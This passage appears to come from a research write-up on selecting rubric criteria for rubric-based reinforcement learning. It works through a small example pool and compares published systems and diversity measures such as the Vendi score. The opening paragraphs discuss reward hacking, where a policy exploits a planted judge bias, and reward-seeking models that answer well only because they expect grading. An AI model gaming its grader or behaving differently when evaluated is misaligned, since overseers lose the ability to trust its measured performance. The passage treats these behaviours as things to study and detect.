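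To tell whether the policy has improved, people need to compare whole answers without seeing the criteria. About 25 comparisons would reliably detect a 78–22 split in preferences, while a 60–40 split takes about 200. Experts should also check a sample of the factual claims, since a long, confident answer can win a comparison despite its errors. If a task has a real outcome, such as whether code passes hidden tests, that outcome is a better measure of improvement than either comparisons or fact checks.

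None of these checks can rule out reward-seeking, because a model that expects to be graded may write good answers for that reason alone. Detecting it requires changing the model's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. The same technique could test the inference about varied criteria. Researchers could train two copies of a model with equal compute and the same judge, one on a narrow pool and one on a varied pool. They could also plant a known bias in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to pinpoint when a policy starts to exploit the bias. Variety could both protect against gaming and favour reward-seeking. If it protects against gaming, the policy trained on the varied pool should exploit the bias later or less. If it favours reward-seeking, that policy's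 answers should change more when documents change its beliefs about what the judge rewards.

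## One small pool under each retention rule

The rules described so far can keep very different criteria from the same pool. Suppose that a policy writes eight responses to a parent who asks how to treat a child's fever. Physicians judge responses 1 to 4 successful and responses 5 to 8 failures. The pool holds six criteria, and a criterion "flags" every response that does not meet it:

| Criterion | Text | Responses flagged |
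|---|---|---|
| c1 | "Answers the question" | None |
| c2 | "Cites sources for its claims" | 5, 6, 7 |
| c3 | "Backs up what it says with references" | 5, 6, 7 |
| c4 | "Uses a numbered list" | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| c5 | "Gives no dangerous dose" | 8 |
| c6 | "States the limits of the evidence" | 5, 7 |

The active set has room for three criteria. Ideally they would catch all four failures, including the dangerous dose in response 8, without penalising the good responses. To keep the arithmetic simple, every criterion has weight 1 and applies to every response, and the judge makes no mistakes.

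### Scoring each criterion separately

Three of the rules give each criterion a score and keep the highest:

| Criterion | Standard deviation | Correlation with success | RuHarness utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| c2 | 0.484 | 0.775 | 1.125 |
| c3 | 0.484 | 0.775 | 1.125 |
| c6 | 0.433 | 0.577 | 0.917 |
| c5 | 0.331 | 0.378 | 0.750 |
| c4 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.125 |
| c1 | 0 | Undefined | Rejected on entry |

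Ranking by standard deviation, as RLER does, keeps c4, c2 and c3. The numbered-list criterion, c4, ranks first because it splits the group in half, although it flags as many good responses as bad ones. Together the three criteria flag all four failures, but they flag response 8 only because it lacks a list. If the policy put the same dangerous dose in a numbered list, none of the three would flag it.

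Ranking by correlation with success removes c4 but keeps c2, c3 and c6, none of which flags response 8. c5 flags only that response, which is a failure, but its correlation is just 0.378 because it passes the other three failures. This is the highest correlation possible for a criterion that flags one response in this group. The rule therefore puts criteria for rare faults at a disadvantage, even when they detect those faults perfectly. Removing the duplicate c3 before ranking makes room for c5, but with only two places the rule would keep c2 and c6 and miss response 8 again.

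RuHarness also measures overlap, so it might be expected to remove the duplicate. Chen and colleagues calculate the full utility as:

utility = D + 0.5C + P + 0.5 × unique catches − 0.5 × overlap

The utility is 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.125 for c2 and 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.125 = 0.75 for c5. Criteria c2 and c3 both get the largest possible overlap penalty but still score above c6. The rule keeps c2, c3 and c6, the same three as the correlation rule.

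The result for c5 depends on whether criteria on probation count among the "remaining criteria" in the published formula, which doesn't specify this. The numbered-list criterion, c4, has a predictive validity of exactly 0, so it never leaves probation. If c4 counts, c5 gets no credit for a unique catch, because c4 also flags response 8. If c4 doesn't count, the utility of c5 rises to 1.0, which beats c6, and the active set becomes c2, c3 and c5. An irrelevant criterion can therefore push out a useful one even though it guides nothing itself.

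These figures are point estimates. RuHarness instead ranks criteria by a cautious estimate that favours those with more evidence, so it would probably rank c5 even lower, because c5's score is based on a single flagged response.

SERPO has no measure of success, so it would have to rank the responses itself. Responses 5, 6 and 7 each fail three of the six criteria and response 8 fails only two, so with equal weights the pool ranks response 8, the dangerous one, above the three that lack sources. Several sets of Good, Normal and Bad responses tie for the widest separation, but c5 gets a utility of 0 with all of them because it either passes all three stored responses or reverses one pair for each pair it gets right.

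### Keeping distinctions or topics

An archive based on distinctions needs four criteria to preserve every dominance relation in this group: c4, c5, c6 and either c2 or c3. It keeps c4, the numbered-list criterion, because no other criterion separates response 1 from response 2. Both responses are successful, so this distinction is unrelated to quality.

With room for only three criteria, the greedy rule from the Coordinate System Archive starts with c4, which separates 16 of the 28 pairs of responses. It then adds c2, which separates 7 of the pairs that are still tied, and c5, which separates 2 more. This set flags all the failures and contains no duplicate, but it also rewards numbered lists.

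Weighted informativeness splits the credit for each distinction among the criteria that make it, which favours the list (c4) even more. The list gets 12.67, c2 and c3 get 5.5 each, c6 gets 5.33 and c5 gets 5.0. The list makes many distinctions that no other criterion makes, and the rule counts that as a sign of value.

Keeping one criterion per topic gives a similar result. If the topics are relevance, evidence, format and safety, then c2, c3 and c6 fall in the same cell, and c2 can be the one kept. Criteria c1, c4 and c5 each have their own cell. Ranking the occupants by correlation leaves c2, c5 and c4. A minimum score for entry would remove c4, but the result would still depend on the labels. If someone labeled c5, the dangerous-dose criterion, as "medical evidence", it would share a cell with c2 and be dropped.

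Dominated Novelty Search needs no topics, but ties cause a problem. Because c2 and c3 perform equally well and nothing else outperforms them, both get an infinite score and keep their places unless the system has a rule for breaking ties.

### Choosing one criterion at a time

All the rules that miss response 8 score criteria without considering what the rest of the active set already catches. A simple alternative is to choose criteria in sequence:

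1. Remove every criterion that shows no relation to success.
2. Choose the criterion that catches the most known failures.
3. Choose the one that catches the most failures not yet caught, and repeat until the places run out or no criterion adds anything.

In the example, the relevance test removes c1 and c4. Of the remaining criteria, c2 and c3 cover the most failures, with three each, so the system can pick the one with clearer wording, say c2. After that, c3 and c6 cover no new failures, while c5 adds response 8. Together, c2 and c5 cover every failure and leave one place in the pool unfilled. Shared sampling, which Rosin and Belew used to pick varied opponents, works in much the same way.

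The relevance test has to come first. Without it, c4 would tie with c5 for the second place, since both catch response 8. A criterion that flagged every response would do even better because it would catch all four failures, even though it wouldn't distinguish them from the other responses.

The choice of active set has a direct effect on training. This table gives the GRPO advantage of each response, with a positive number meaning that training makes the response more likely:

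| Active set | Responses 1 and 3 (good) | 2 and 4 (good) | 5 and 7 (bad) | 6 (bad) | 8 (dangerous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2, c3, c4 (standard deviation) | +1.29 | +0.26 | −0.77 | −1.81 | +0.26 |
| c2, c3, c6 (correlation or RuHarness utility) | +0.76 | +0.76 | −1.51 | −0.76 | +0.76 |
| c2, c3, c5 (RuHarness utility, ignoring c4) | +0.94 | +0.94 | −1.21 | −1.21 | −0.13 |
| c2, c5, c6 (correlation after removing c3) | +0.90 | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
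| c2, c4, c5 (distinctions or topics) | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| c2, c5 (one at a time) | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The first two sets reinforce response 8, the dangerous one. The first set does so even though its criteria flag all four failures, because the response loses one point for its missing list but gains two for its sources. In the third set, the duplicate c3 nearly cancels the penalty for the dangerous dose. The fifth set penalises that dose heavily but treats good responses without a list the same as bad responses with one. Only the last set gives every good response the same positive advantage and every bad one the same negative advantage.

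The clean result depends on how the example was built, and choosing one criterion at a time does not always find the best set. Suppose there are six failures and room for two criteria. One criterion catches the first three failures, another the last three, and a third the middle four. The rule starts with the third criterion because it catches the most, and adding either of the others brings the total to five. The first two together would have caught all six. Still, a standard result in optimization guarantees that the method catches at least 63% as many failures as the best possible set of the same size.

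Counting failures also treats a missing source and a dangerous dose as equally serious. If the pool had room for only one criterion, the rule would choose c2. A developer could weight the failures by severity. If response 8 counted as much as four ordinary failures, the rule would pick c5 first.

The relevance test needs more than the eight responses in this example. If a criterion flagged three of the eight at random, all three would be failures 7% of the time. For two flags the chance is 21%, and for one flag it is 50%. So eight responses can't establish that c5 is relevant, even if its relevance seems obvious to a reader. If half of all responses fail, five random flags would all fall on failures only 3% of the time. A criterion that flags one response in eight would need about 40 judged responses to produce five flags. Until then, a developer may have to use human judgement rather than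 statistics to admit safety checks that rarely flag a response.

None of the systems described earlier trains a policy with this selection rule, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on analogies with coevolution.

### Using the spare place

The spare place could go to a backup criterion, which might still catch the failure if the judge overlooks a missing source under c2. Criterion c3 covers responses 5, 6 and 7, while c6 covers only 5 and 7. But c3 restates c2, so the judge will probably make the same mistake on both. Adding c3 would also double the weight on sources.

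Another use is to keep checking a saturated criterion such as c1. Adding it to c2 and c5 would leave the advantages in the last row unchanged but guard against later failures on c1. All the scoring rules above would have dropped c1.

The system could also make c1 more demanding. *RuACT* splits a saturated criterion into narrower ones, keeps those that separate the current responses and divides the original weight among them. For example, c1 might become "answers every part of the question" and "gives advice suited to the child's age". If only the second separates the responses, it gets all of c1's weight. RARE would instead replace c1 with a check on some other difference, which might be unrelated to answering the question. The full RuACT method beat ordinary GRPO and reweighting on four medical and scientific benchmarks, but it also handles criteria that every response fails, so the gain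 may not come from splitting alone.

### How to measure the diversity of a set

A developer needs a measure of diversity to tell whether a pool is becoming repetitive, but the common measures give conflicting results for this example.

**Text similarity** may identify c3 as a paraphrase of c2, depending on the threshold, but it can't show that c2 flags everything c6 flags in this group.

**Overlap of flagged responses**, measured by Jaccard similarity, is 1 for c2 and c3, 0.67 for c2 and c6, and 0 for c2 and c5. Counting all matching marks, including passes, is less informative because most criteria agree about good responses. By that measure, c2 and c6 agree on seven of eight responses, or 87.5%, just short of the 90% that *SERPO* requires for a merge. SERPO accepts as few as three shared responses as evidence, and on responses 1 to 3 all the criteria except c4 agree. To guard against false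 matches, SERPO also asks a language model twice whether the two criteria mean the same thing, reversing their order the second time.

Removing a criterion that has **unique catches** would leave some responses unflagged, but a criterion without any isn't always safe to remove. In the set c2, c3 and c5, neither c2 nor c3 has unique catches because they duplicate each other, yet removing both would leave responses 5, 6 and 7 unflagged. The system therefore has to remove criteria one at a time and recalculate unique catches after each removal.

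**Coverage** measures what the set catches as a whole. Chen and colleagues track it for RuHarness's ten active criteria, but only to analyse their runs, since the ranking scores each criterion separately. Coverage doesn't penalise duplicates, and it can be too high if irrelevant criteria count, as with c4.

An **effective number** summarises the variety of a whole set in one figure. Friedman and Dieng proposed such a measure in *The Vendi Score* (2022), based on ideas from ecology. For n items, it starts with a table K of the similarity between every pair, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ are never negative and add up to 1. Each eigenvalue can be read as the share of the set that belongs to one independent pattern. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

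Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all the items are identical, to n, the number of items, when they have nothing in common. For the set c2, c3 and c5, with Jaccard similarity as the measure, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the entropy is 0.64 and the score is 1.89. As *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains, this means the set is as diverse as 1.89 completely dissimilar items. The score is slightly below 2 because two of the three criteria are about sources. Removing c3 raises the score to exactly 2.

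The average dissimilarity between pairs is simpler than the Vendi score, but it always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't show how many different things a set of criteria checks. Two unrelated criteria and ten unrelated criteria both average 1, whereas their Vendi scores are 2 and 10.

The next table compares these measures for several active sets. The last column leaves out c4, since its flags are unrelated to success:

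| Active set | Average dissimilarity | Vendi score | Failures caught by relevant criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| c4, c5, c6 | 0.92 | 2.94 | 3 of 4 |
| c2, c4, c5 | 0.86 | 2.91 | 4 of 4 |
| c2, c5, c6 | 0.78 | 2.55 | 4 of 4 |
| c2, c5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4 of 4 |
| c2, c3, c5 | 0.67 | 1.89 | 4 of 4 |
| c2, c3, c4 | 0.56 | 1.87 | 3 of 4 |
| c2, c3, c6 | 0.22 | 1.51 | 3 of 4 |

The set with the highest Vendi score catches response 6 only because the response lacks a list, while a pair with a much lower score catches everything. Choosing criteria to maximise the score would therefore favour irrelevant ones. It would also favour saturated ones such as c1, which flags nothing and so overlaps with no other criterion. For example, the set c1, c2 and c5 scores 3, the maximum for three criteria.

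The Vendi score is more useful for detecting redundancy in the pool than for choosing which criteria to keep. If a pool grows from 20 to 40 criteria while its score stays near 8, most of the new criteria repeat old ones. The compute needed for the score grows with the cube of the number of items, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), but for a few hundred criteria it is trivial compared with the compute the judge uses. As with the redundancy check suggested for Pareto archives, the flags should come from a fixed set of stored responses, so that a change in the policy doesn't alter the score.

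A developer can also adjust how much rare criteria count. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores with different "orders". For c2, c3 and c5, order 0 counts the nonzero eigenvalues and gives 2. Order 1 is the ordinary score of 1.89, order 2 gives 1.80, and infinite order, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, gives 1.50. Low orders are better for detecting a rare check such as c5, and high orders are better for detecting that one requirement dominates the pool.

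None of these similarity scores measures whether a criterion is valid. Guan and colleagues had people judge validity in their audit of EvoRubric. They defined effective diversity as the number of distinct, valid criteria beyond the permanent list, divided by the number of stored criteria. It fell from 92% to 76% during training for a 14-billion-parameter model, and also fell for the smaller model described earlier. If reviewers rejected the demand for a numbered list as arbitrary, the set c2, c3 and c4 would score 33% by this measure and the pair c2 and c5 would score 100%.

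### The published designs side by side

The systems differ most in what they treat as evidence that a criterion is good, and only ARBOR and RuHarness score criteria against an outside result. SERPO does guard against one common irrelevant trait, response length. When its pool is full, it rejects a new criterion if the correlation between its marks and response length exceeds 0.75.

No system in the table selects its active set by what the criteria catch together. RuHarness comes closest with its credit for unique catches.

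| System | Admission | Active set | Retirement | Size limit | Outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLER | Any new criterion the writer proposes | Permanent, stored and new criteria | No score spread, or outside the top five | 5 per prompt, plus permanent ones | None |
| ARBOR | Drafts need score spread and no negative correlation with correctness; a model then merges them | The best predictor of correctness and one in rotation | Little spread for more than five uses, negative correlation, or replacement when full | 6, shared by all questions | Correct answers |
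| AMARIS | A model's diagnosis, informed by past edits | The whole shared list | A model's decision, except for permanent criteria | No fixed number; about 23 on average | Correct answers, when available |
| RuHarness | Entry check, then probation | Top ten by cautious utility | Weak prediction of failure for three rounds, or four rounds without use | 10 in use; no stated limit on storage | Task outcomes |
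| SERPO | When full, must beat the weakest criterion | All, weighted by utility | Bottom quarter on three visits in a row | 15 per question | None |
| EvoRubric | Validity check and agreement with other lists | Permanent criteria, plus stored and new ones that separate responses | Mastered by every response, or oldest when full | 10 per question, plus permanent ones | None |
| RARE | Must address a difference the list misses | The whole list | Only when every response fully meets it | Fixed length, initially 3 to 8 per prompt | None |
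| RACE | A trained writer produces a new list | The whole new list | Discarded after use | Nothing stored | None |
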